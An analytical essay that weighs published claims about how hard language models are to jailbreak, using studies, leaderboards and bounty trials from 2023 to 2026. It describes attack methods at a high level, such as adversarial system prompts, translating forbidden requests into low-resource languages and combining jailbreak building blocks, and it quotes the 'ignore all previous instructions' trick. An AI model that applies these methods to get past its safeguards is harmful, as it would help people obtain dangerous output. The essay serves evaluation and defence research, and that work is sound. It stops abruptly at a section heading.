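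Albert, who ran the jailbreak website, was probably the best-informed reader of OpenAI's figures. In his newsletter's *Report #4*, headlined "GPT-4 has ruined jailbreaks", he took OpenAI to be saying that it had reduced "adversarial outputs" by 82%, which he thought was far too high to be true. He then tried all of the roughly 70 jailbreaks on his site, found that only seven still worked well, and decided that the company was about right. Most of the others could still get GPT-4 to swear and make mildly offensive jokes, but failed when he asked for something like instructions for building a weapon.

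This test was useful and supports the prediction that developers would fix known jailbreaks, although an attacker needs only one of the seven prompts that still worked. Its result matches OpenAI's figure largely by coincidence, because OpenAI counted forbidden requests that the model answered, while Albert counted prompts that still worked. His prompts were also on the site because they had worked on earlier models, so some decline was likely with any new model.

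Albert strongly believed that people would create new jailbreaks, and he was right. He also thought that they would no longer be able to "pump out jailbreak after jailbreak" and would have to think carefully about how the model worked. That second prediction held up less well, at least for people who could program. The automated method that Kolter and his colleagues published in July had a reported success rate of 47% on the March version of GPT-4.

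The figure spread without its qualifications. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), posted on 5 April, gives the 82% in a section on protecting children, with no starting rate and no description of the prompts. A different section says that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab". SiliconANGLE (2023) repeated the figure that day. Tech Monitor described how researchers had tricked ChatGPT into playing an evil AI, reported that OpenAI said this was less likely with GPT-4, and quoted the 82% in support. The quotation was accurate, but OpenAI's sentence was about requests for disallowed content and did not mention tricks. An OpenAI product page was more careful, attributing the result to "our internal evaluations" and listing adversarial prompts among the model's known limitations.

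### Toxic text under attack

Outside researchers soon tested what happened when people tried to break the rules. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, used the March version of GPT-4 and the same public dataset as OpenAI's toxicity figure. They selected 1,200 harmless sentence openings and 1,200 that were especially likely to provoke toxic text. Each model completed every opening 25 times, and an automatic scorer rated the results. The researchers then calculated the share of openings that produced at least one toxic completion.

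They first ran the test with an ordinary system prompt. For the attack, they told the model in both the system prompt and the user's message that it could ignore OpenAI's policy and that offensive language was welcome.

| Instructions | Sentence openings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Harmless | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | Provocative | 32% | 31% |
| Adversarial | Harmless | 99% | 100% |
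| Adversarial | Provocative | 98% | 100% |

Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on harmless openings and about the same on provocative ones. Much of the gap between the 31% and OpenAI's 0.73% comes from how they were counted. OpenAI reported the share of completions that were toxic, while Wang and colleagues reported the share of openings that produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries. If tries were independent, a rate of 0.73% per completion would produce at least one toxic result for 17% of openings. The provocative openings were also chosen to be difficult, and OpenAI did not say which part of the dataset it had used.

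Under attack, GPT-4 lost its advantage over GPT-3.5. Both models produced toxic text for nearly every opening, and GPT-4's was more toxic. Wang and colleagues scored the most toxic of the 25 completions for each harmless opening, and the average was 0.91 out of 1 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-3.5. The largest version of GPT-3, an older model without this kind of safety training, produced toxic text for 31% of the harmless openings without being told to be offensive. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 did worse because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

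Offensive language is a fairly mild harm, and Albert had found that prompts that got GPT-4 to swear often failed to get anything dangerous. The near-100% rate is therefore not an estimate of the chance of getting weapons instructions. The attack also used the system prompt, which ordinary ChatGPT users could not edit at the time. Microsoft Research's *DecodingTrust* (2023), a blog post about the study, said the weaknesses did not affect Microsoft's customer-facing services at the time, partly because finished products have further safeguards around the model. OpenAI had drawn the same distinction between training a model and protecting it at deployment.

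Bo Li, one of the study's lead authors, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that a trusted third party, as well as the company itself, should carry out stress tests. In GPT-4's case, OpenAI's figure and hers came from the same dataset, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would not have learned that a few sentences of instruction could reverse the result.

### Forbidden requests in other languages

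The other test used no jailbreak prompt. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) took 520 harmful requests that Kolter and his colleagues had published with their automated attack. They put each request through Google Translate, gave the translation to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the answer back into English. People then judged whether the model had engaged with the request, refused it or given an unclear answer.

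In English, GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the requests, or five of the 520. It engaged with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic, which are low-resource languages, meaning that relatively little text is available for training. The rates were lower in two other low-resource languages, Hmong (29%) and Guarani (16%), mainly because GPT-4 gave so many unclear answers, often just identifying the language or translating the request. In the eight better-resourced languages, which included Italian, Arabic and Thai, the rate stayed below 15%.

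The English result fits OpenAI's claim well. GPT-4 refused 99% of plain English requests for forbidden content. OpenAI had warned in the system card that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and had not tested them thoroughly in other languages. Yet its technical report presented GPT-4's command of languages such as Welsh and Swahili as a strength. Yong and colleagues identified this gap between the model's language abilities and its safeguards as a case of mismatched generalisation.

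Yong and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries all four low-resource languages and needs only one to work. This attacker succeeded on 79% of the requests. If success in each language were independent, the four separate rates would imply 84%. For the four medium-resource languages, the attacker succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 29% under independence. For the four high-resource languages, the figures were 11% and 13%. So some requests were easier than others in several languages at once, and the repeated-attempts formula gives estimates that are only somewhat too high. Even this attacker hardly adapts, since the four translations are fixed in advance. A person could also have reworded the request after each refusal.

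The judges in this study counted an attempt as successful if the model engaged with the request, even if its instructions were not useful. Some answers were less detailed than those obtained with English jailbreaks. GPT-4 also misunderstood some translations, for instance taking a request for a computer script to be about a script for a play. The researchers tested only one version of one model and could not say how it had learned these languages.

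They ran several older jailbreaks for comparison. One, which encodes the request, worked on only 0.2% of requests, down from about a third in tests by Wei and colleagues that spring. The two studies used different requests, but OpenAI may well have fixed this attack in between. The most popular prompt on Albert's website in September 2023 still worked on 56% of requests, six months after he announced in his newsletter that GPT-4 had ruined jailbreaks.

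OpenAI's 82% figure is compatible with all of these results because it measures how the model responds to direct requests. It does not support Tech Monitor's inference that tricks had become less likely to work. Translating a request into Zulu multiplied its success rate by 55, a much larger change than the five- to sixfold reduction that an 82% cut represents. By February 2025, when it published the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI was testing known jailbreaks separately from ordinary refusals.

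## The claim that each new model is harder to jailbreak

OpenAI's 82% figure compared GPT-4 with the model before it. Over the next two years, other launch announcements also claimed that the new model was safer than its predecessor, though not immune to jailbreaks. If that were true of every release, the gains would accumulate, and jailbreaking would eventually become too much trouble for nearly everyone.

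### What Anthropic and OpenAI said at later launches

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, after scoring it on a large set of harmful prompts with an automated test and regular manual checks. According to Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3, the version Wei and colleagues had tested that spring.

The announcement gives no rate for either model, so it is unclear what doubled. If Claude 2 gave harmless responses twice as often as Claude 1.3, then Claude 1.3 gave them at most half the time, which seems far too low for a model that Anthropic had advertised as safer. Anthropic more likely meant that harmful responses had halved. As with the 82% figure, the remaining rate is unknown.

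Anthropic didn't say how many of the prompts used to count Claude 2's harmless responses were jailbreaks and how many were plain requests. It did say that it had been working to make the model "harder to prompt" into dangerous output, and that no model was immune from jailbreaks. Engadget's *Anthropic releases Claude 2, a more capable, less gullible AI chatbot* described the model as "harder to fool". That is close to Anthropic's own wording, but a count of harmless responses can't support it unless the prompts included tricks.

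A year later, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (18 July 2024) described the small, cheap model of that name as the first to use the company's instruction hierarchy method, which "helps to improve the model's ability to resist jailbreaks" and prompt injections. It didn't give the size of the improvement or name a model for comparison.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued that models are easy to attack because they give all text the same authority, like a computer on which any program can run with full privileges. They proposed giving the developer's system message the most authority, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools, such as web search results.

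The researchers generated two kinds of training example to teach the ranking. In one, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher one. They split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the other, the instructions conflict, and the model learns to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent, or to refuse if it can't continue. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write injected instructions, rewarding it whenever it confused the first.

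Wallace and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether the hierarchy training would still help models resist them. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 Turbo model with the hierarchy examples and another without them. They combined unsafe requests with jailbreaks known to work on ChatGPT and others from Albert's website, and had GPT-4 judge whether each model refused. The hierarchy training raised resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%.

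This is better evidence than a launch comparison, because the two models had similar training apart from the examples under test. But it doesn't show as clearly that the hierarchy itself produced the gain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction. Their tests also put the jailbreaks in the system message, the one place whose instructions the model was being trained to obey. The training may instead have made the model more likely to refuse anything that looks like an attack. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak and harmless questions about its system message, which would fit this explanation. The researchers expected more data to fix these refusals, and thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

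Some reports of the launch were much more confident. Dutta (2024) wrote that the technique "will stop" people from jailbreaking the model. Olivier Godement, who led OpenAI's platform for developers, made a narrower claim. He said in Qian's *GPT-4o Mini tackles the "ignore all previous instructions" trick* that the hierarchy would prevent the prompt injections that had become an internet joke. Even this was too optimistic. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* notes that within days the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried common prompt injections on the model and found that the hierarchy made little difference. The Decoder reported that the first jailbreaks for GPT-4o mini were already circulating.

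OpenAI was still working on the method in March 2026, when its researchers wrote that robust behaviour of this kind is difficult to train (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026). A model that obeys the wrong instruction may have misunderstood the ranking, or it may have failed to follow instructions in general. Conflicts between instructions can be subtle, and a model can learn to score well by refusing too much.

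### Why the launch figures do not form a trend

| Source | What the company measured | Compared with | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content | GPT-3.5 | Starting rate, prompts, a separate jailbreak result |
| Claude 2, July 2023 | "2x better" at harmless responses | Claude 1.3 | Both rates, prompts, share of jailbreaks |
| Instruction hierarchy experiment, April 2024 | Over 30% more resistance to known jailbreaks | GPT-3.5 Turbo without the hierarchy training | New attacks, a released model |
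| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | Nothing | No model named | Any figure |

These three results can't be combined into one overall reduction in harmful answers. Treating them as successive falls of 82%, 50% and 30% would leave about 6% of the original number, a fall of 94% in 16 months, but that figure doesn't describe any model that anyone could use. No comparison used the improved model from the previous one as its baseline. Claude 2 was compared with another Anthropic model, and the hierarchy experiment used a relative of the model that GPT-4 had already beaten. The measures also differed. OpenAI counted responses to forbidden requests, Anthropic counted harmless responses to its own prompts, and Wallace and colleagues counted refusals of public jailbreaks.

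Using the same test for every model helps, but the result still depends on choices unrelated to progress, such as which models to include. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten using eleven jailbreak techniques. The techniques raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 points on average, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly no change. A sample of six small models and two large ones with the same averages would have shown an increase of about 16 points.

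Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked plainly. These models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests. Maple and colleagues also suggest that some models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The AI graders also tended to classify safe responses as unsafe.

A company's newer models have not always scored higher than its older ones when the same organisation tested them. On the security index published by the firm CalypsoAI, where a higher score means better security, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 67.95, the later GPT-4.1 scored 54.21, and GPT-5 then scored 82.34. The index combines jailbreaks with prompt injections, so it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks alone.

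A model's score can also go out of date without a new release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from day to day, and cites this as evidence that developers keep modifying the models' safeguards. The test therefore has to be repeated often, and a score from launch day may no longer apply a month later.

According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity rating for individual jailbreaks, with criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft scale from July (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Such ratings would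 help people judge whether the remaining jailbreaks are getting less serious, which a success rate can't show.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute avoids some of these problems by timing its own staff as they search for a universal jailbreak. In its best-known result, the time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, the institute's Xander Davies described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. He said he would have been very happy to hear of such a result six months earlier.

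He also called time a rough metric, and it could mislead in either direction. The ten-minute attack was already public, so its time doesn't include the work of inventing it. If the testers had started from nothing, the earlier model might have taken hours too. But they had six more months of practice when they attacked the later model, which should have made it look easier than it was. The testers are also professionals who attack models all day, so we can't tell from their times how long a novice would take, or whether one would succeed.

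Davies's team at the institute needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for the narrow category of biological misuse that its developer had set out to guard against. The same model took about ten minutes to jailbreak for other kinds of harmful content. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the gain between the two releases. Davies attributed the difference to companies' deliberate investment in defending against a small set of requests.

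Whether a new model is harder to jailbreak may therefore depend on the type of misuse. A terrorist looking for help with a pathogen could need a day's work where a year earlier they needed almost none, while a user who wants abusive jokes notices little change. Davies thought this was why public reports seemed to contradict each other. A company's launch document can accurately report that a model resists biological misuse, and somebody can still post real toxic output from it soon afterwards.

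He also found large differences between companies. His team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. According to the talk's summary, models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Davies's team had nonetheless broken every model it had tried. The team built more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and Davies expected attacks to keep getting more complex wherever there were dedicated adversaries. Seven hours of skilled work is a serious obstacle to someone acting on impulse but a minor one for an organised group, which needs to do the work only once for each version of the safeguards if the resulting jailbreak works reliably.

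### The constitutional classifier trials

Much of the improvement in the protected categories came from systems built around the model. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented example. The company writes a list, called a constitution, of the kinds of content it wants to allow and forbid. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, including versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples, one that checks the user's input and one that can stop the model's answer partway through. If the company discovers a new kind of attack, it can revise the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining the model.

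Anthropic published its first results in early 2025. It had invited people to attack a prototype safeguard on one of its models, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

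Anthropic then built a practical version and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though running the system took about 24% more computing power. Readers could learn much more from these results, which included the success rates with and without the classifiers and the effect on ordinary users, than from the Claude 2 announcement, though the test used only prompts that were fixed in advance.

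People who could rewrite their prompts did better. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a public demonstration with eight levels, each a forbidden question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations over about 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels, and one did so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

The earlier trial's result still stands, because the two systems differed and the later one had to let far more harmless requests through. But the demonstration shows that failing to find a universal jailbreak in a few thousand hours can be weak evidence that none exists, since another few thousand hours of searching found one. The classifiers still made jailbreaking much harder. Hobbyists used to do it in an afternoon, but more than 300 people who tried in the demonstration failed.

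Anthropic deployed constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Davies's team also attacked them, reported its findings and worked with the company on fixes. In June 2026, during the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Willison noted that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, a related model. That record is impressive if true, but it covers only one kind of attack. A group with a single project needs only a jailbreak that gets it help with that project, and might put a great deal of work into finding one.

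### What the 2026 comparisons found

Until 2026, most public evidence about a company's progress compared its new model with its old one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that a model can improve on its predecessor and still be insecure by any common standard. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies.

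To build the test in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They didn't copy public prompts word for word, because they expected companies to have patched those. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

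To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to pass three rounds of tests on a given model in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The first round used eight harmful requests and the second used 24 others, and a combination advanced if it worked on at least half of them. The third round used all 72 requests in the domain, and the combination had to work on at least 75% of them.

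| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

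About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak on Grok, as were more than three-quarters of the expert's choices. All the models refused nearly every request made without a jailbreak, so a test of plain requests would have shown little difference between them.

FAR.AI's launch post says the $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report counts a jailbreak if it works in any one domain, and the expert's combinations produced no biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They are much more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

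The two zeros are impressive, but they don't show that Claude Fable 5 has no universal jailbreaks. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random draw of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's failure makes a share that high less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. In a sample that people had checked, the automated graders missed about 24% of the jailbreaks and wrongly counted about 2% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. The graders didn't check whether the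 harmful answers were accurate.

FAR.AI also ran the test on some earlier models, so successive releases can be compared directly. It found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so the test was too easy to show whether the successors were stronger. With expert guidance, the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more vulnerable, and random search found more universal jailbreaks on it overall.

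The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models. It comes from Gray Swan, a security company run by Matt Fredrikson, one of Kolter's co-authors on the automated attack of 2023. Gray Swan has tested 54 models with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and the tracker gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of developers' training data. Jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded in 2.9% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

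Over 100 independent attempts, though, these rates would give at least one success 95% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and almost every time for Gemini 4 Neon. The difference between the two companies would therefore hardly matter to someone who automates the attempts, although it would matter to someone who tries only twice. A success here is a single break, which is much easier to achieve than FAR.AI's universal jailbreak, so a rate above zero does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than the GPT-5.6 Sol that FAR.AI tested.

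Gray Swan collects new attacks through public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported prizes of $300,000. In the contest of late November 2026, attackers broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra least often, in 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL most often, in 11.4%. The average success rate is a poor measure of what the best attackers can do, because results vary widely between participants. According to contest figures on the tracker, 1,179 of 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, and those 1,179 had 157,308 successes in total, or about 133 each.

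Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the newest of the three comparisons, was published on 1 December and introduces an index that combines five tests, one of which consists of common jailbreak techniques. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and, with less weight, for answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. The index is a sensible way to choose a product, but a model's score can rise because it has stopped refusing harmless requests, with no change in how hard it is to jailbreak.

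Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and plans to add more sophisticated attacks later. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters they run, and tests models with downloadable weights on its own machines without safety classifiers. Some of the gap between the two groups will therefore come from the classifiers. The choice is still fair, because anyone who downloads a model for a harmful purpose can leave the classifiers out.

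### Why the average can improve while some developers lag

Suppose four companies each sell a model that can be jailbroken by 20% of attacks. Two of them invest heavily and cut the rate to 1%, and the other two do nothing. The average falls to 10.5%, so it would be accurate to report that jailbreaks across the industry had become about half as likely to work. But an attacker can choose one of the two unchanged models and still succeed 20% of the time. The average applies only to someone who picks a model at random, which attackers have no reason to do.

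The real differences are larger than in this example. FAR.AI's cheapest and most expensive models differed in cost by more than a hundredfold. Timm and colleagues worry that terrorists refused by one model could try another. Public safety may depend more on the least-defended capable model than on the best-defended one. Strong safeguards still limit what people can do with the most capable models, though, and attackers who keep trying other models after a refusal have more chances to get caught.

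The lag doesn't seem to come from a shortage of ideas, since Timm and colleagues say that the companies with weaker safeguards could close the gap using methods that others have already described in public. They credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. Gleave, who had spent a decade studying such attacks, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending against people bent on causing harm, according to The Cognitive Revolution. But a company that spends a year on classifiers has to pay for engineers and extra computing, and it annoys customers. Because much of the benefit goes to people who never use its product, some companies will do less than others unless they are forced to do more.

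Even the leading companies' models still fail some tests. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each produced feasible plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). In July, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, according to Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026).

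These results may be consistent with FAR.AI's two zeros, because a model can pass FAR.AI's test and fail the government's. The government's investigators needed only one plan from each platform and could adjust their approach as they went, while FAR.AI required a fixed method that worked on three-quarters of the requests in a domain.

Even a leading company's new model can refuse harmful requests less reliably than its predecessor. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio tested early versions of it, including one without the separate biological classifiers. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused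 every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would not have noticed that the model's own refusals had weakened.

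## The claim that users would stop needing jailbreaks

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected people to jailbreak less because they would have less reason to. He said so on the Lex Fridman Podcast on 25 March 2023, eleven days after GPT-4's launch, when Fridman asked him how OpenAI could prevent jailbreaks and whether the problem could be solved.

### Altman's answer

Altman replied that OpenAI wanted users to have a lot of control over its models "within some very broad bounds", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. He thought "the whole reason for jailbreaking" was that the company had not yet worked out how to give people this control. The more it solved that problem, he said, "the less need there'll be for jailbreaking".

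Altman's forecast is hard to prove wrong. He gave no date, threshold or probability, even a slight fall would count as "less need", and the forecast applies only if OpenAI gives users more control. But he did name a cause, which makes his reasoning easier to examine than a bare promise of improvement.

He had described this kind of control earlier in the interview, when Fridman asked about political bias. He thought no single default could seem neutral to everybody, so he wanted users to steer the model themselves, particularly through the system message. But OpenAI had just named system messages as the easiest way to jailbreak GPT-4, and users could write one to request either a blunter assistant or an unscrupulous one.

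Altman's conclusion depends on three premises: most people who jailbreak want something legitimate, the developer can give it to them without also giving dangerous help to others, and the people the developer can't satisfy are too few or too ineffective to matter. Altman asserted a stronger version of the first premise, since "the whole reason" excludes other motives. He did not argue for the second or the third.

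### Why people jailbreak

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) includes figures on why people jailbreak chatbots. In June and July 2024, the researchers screened 3,270 British adults and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Because many people jailbreak without knowing the word, the researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway. About a quarter of the 906, or 231 people, had tried.

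The 231 respondents could choose more than one reason. Slightly over half chose each of these: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits, and finding specific information. Two people added reasons of their own, and both fit Altman's argument very well because better controls could satisfy them. One person was writing a book that needed a gory scene, and the other knew that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

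By Altman's own account, lack of control was not the only reason people jailbreak chatbots. Some do it to see whether it can be done, and they will have that reason for as long as any limit exists. Moments before his prediction, Altman told Fridman that he had worked on jailbreaking an iPhone when he was young and "thought it was so cool". He had also said that people "really want to push on the edges of these systems".

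The survey is much weaker evidence about dangerous users. Grosse and Ebert did not offer harmful intent as a possible motive, so a person who wanted a recipe for poison would have had to choose "specific information". Few such people would admit their intent to a researcher. The figures also include even feeble attempts and don't show what the chatbot had refused. They support the view that many jailbreakers are ordinary users, but they can't be used to estimate, even roughly, what share are dangerous.

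People who publish jailbreaks are mostly casual too. Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreak prompts, 632 had done so only once. But 28 accounts shared them for more than 100 days, posting about nine prompts each, which anyone could copy. An account's history doesn't reveal a motive, but these look like enthusiasts, who might continue even if chatbots were more permissive.

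### The iPhone comparison

Altman supported his prediction with an analogy to iPhone jailbreaking. People began jailbreaking phones in 2007, when Apple released the first iPhone, according to *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026). "People don't really jailbreak iPhones that much anymore," Altman told Fridman. He explained that jailbreaking had "gotten harder for sure" and that "you can just do a lot of stuff now".

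The decline in phone jailbreaking supports Altman's prediction only to the extent that people stopped because Apple now lets them do what they wanted. Others may still want to jailbreak their phones but can't find a method that works, or can't be bothered with a difficult one. If this second group is large, the decline supports a different prediction, that developers can make each version harder to break. Separating the two effects would require a device whose maker relaxed the rules but left the security holes open, or closed the holes but kept the rules. Altman gave no figures for the decline or its causes.

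Fridman also suggested a comparison with music piracy and Spotify, presumably meaning that people pirated less once they had a convenient legal service. This is the better analogy in one respect, because copying a music file stayed easy.

Both comparisons fail when the user wants to hurt somebody. A person who installs an unapproved app on an iPhone mostly puts their own phone at risk, and Apple can remove the need for a jailbreak by approving the app. A music pirate wants music, which a company can sell. But OpenAI can't responsibly offer a setting for people who want help making a nerve agent, so they would still need a jailbreak even if the company loosened its restrictions for everyone else.

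OpenAI does have one advantage over Apple. Unlike a jailbroken phone, which its owner has in hand, ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can watch for abuse and close accounts.

### The people who remain

Altman told Fridman that people were "mostly good", though not all of them all the time, and that "there will be harm caused by this tool". He may have thought that few users were dangerous, or that OpenAI would handle them by other means.

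A small share of users can still be a lot of people. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and a quarter of them have tried to jailbreak it, as in the British survey. If better controls satisfied 99.9% of those 25 million, 25,000 would remain. Most of them would probably be harmless enthusiasts, but only one has to find and post a universal jailbreak.

Altman's policy of giving ordinary users what they want could still improve safety even if it deterred no attackers, and this is a better argument for the policy than the one he gave. Suppose a company's monitoring flags 10,000 jailbreak attempts a day, ten of them from people planning serious harm. A reviewer has to read 1,000 attempts, on average, to find a dangerous one. If looser rules eliminate 95% of the innocent attempts and none of the dangerous ones, about 510 attempts remain, and the reviewer has to read only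 51 on average.

The policy would also have a drawback, because OpenAI was using curious users as unpaid testers. Altman said in the interview that the whole world would be more creative than OpenAI and every red-teamer it could hire. If hobbyists lost interest in jailbreaking because the chatbot was permissive, the company would hear about fewer vulnerabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute's figures for how long attacks take, for biological misuse and for other harmful content, suggest that developers have adopted part of the idea by concentrating their defences on a few dangerous subjects.

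### Where to put the limit

Some rules are easy to relax. Once OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to answer questions about cheap cigarettes, nobody needed a jailbreak to get those answers. For harder subjects, "very broad bounds" is too vague, because the developer has to decide which answers fall outside those bounds.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, argue that researchers had neglected the decision about what counts as unsafe output. They divide any defence into two stages. The developer first defines unsafe output, through written rules or human-labelled examples, and then enforces the definition by training the model or screening its inputs or outputs. If the definition omits some harmful answers, an attacker can ask for those, and even perfect enforcement won't block them.

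To study enforcement separately, the researchers defined an unsafe answer as one containing the word "purple", which left no gaps in the definition. They trained three small models to avoid the word, using 2,841 questions that invite it, such as what colour you get by mixing red and blue. All three models avoided it every time on new questions of the same sort. The researchers then used Kolter's automated method to search for strings of text that would make the models say "purple" when added to a question. With these strings added, no model avoided the word more than 3.5% of the time.

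Adversarial training could not reliably stop the models from saying even one word. After the researchers trained the models on these strings, the strings no longer worked. But when the researchers searched for new strings, the models avoided the word only 0% to 8.7% of the time. The attackers in this experiment could see the models' weights, which users of ChatGPT can't, so the figures overstate the danger to a closed model.

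A filter that blocks every answer containing "purple" can't fail. Kim and colleagues concluded that output filtering is already a robust defence for a developer with a good definition of what to block, though it slows responses somewhat, and that no defence will work without such a definition.

The second half of that conclusion is more convincing than the first. A filter can spot a forbidden word by reading the answer alone, and the researchers deliberately limited themselves to text that is harmful whatever the question was. For many real requests, whether the answer is harmful depends on more than its text. The same paragraph about a chemical may help a poisoner or a doctor, and a filter that reads only the paragraph can't distinguish the two cases. A more exact definition of unsafe text won't solve this, because the text is identical in both.

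A bad definition also hurts the users whom Altman wanted to satisfy. HarmBench, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, has a classifier built to recognise harmful answers. Kim and colleagues used it to filter one model's answers to harmless reading-comprehension questions. The classifier rejected 64.3% of the answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. Users of a chatbot with that filter would have more reason to look for a jailbreak.

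### "Fix this code"

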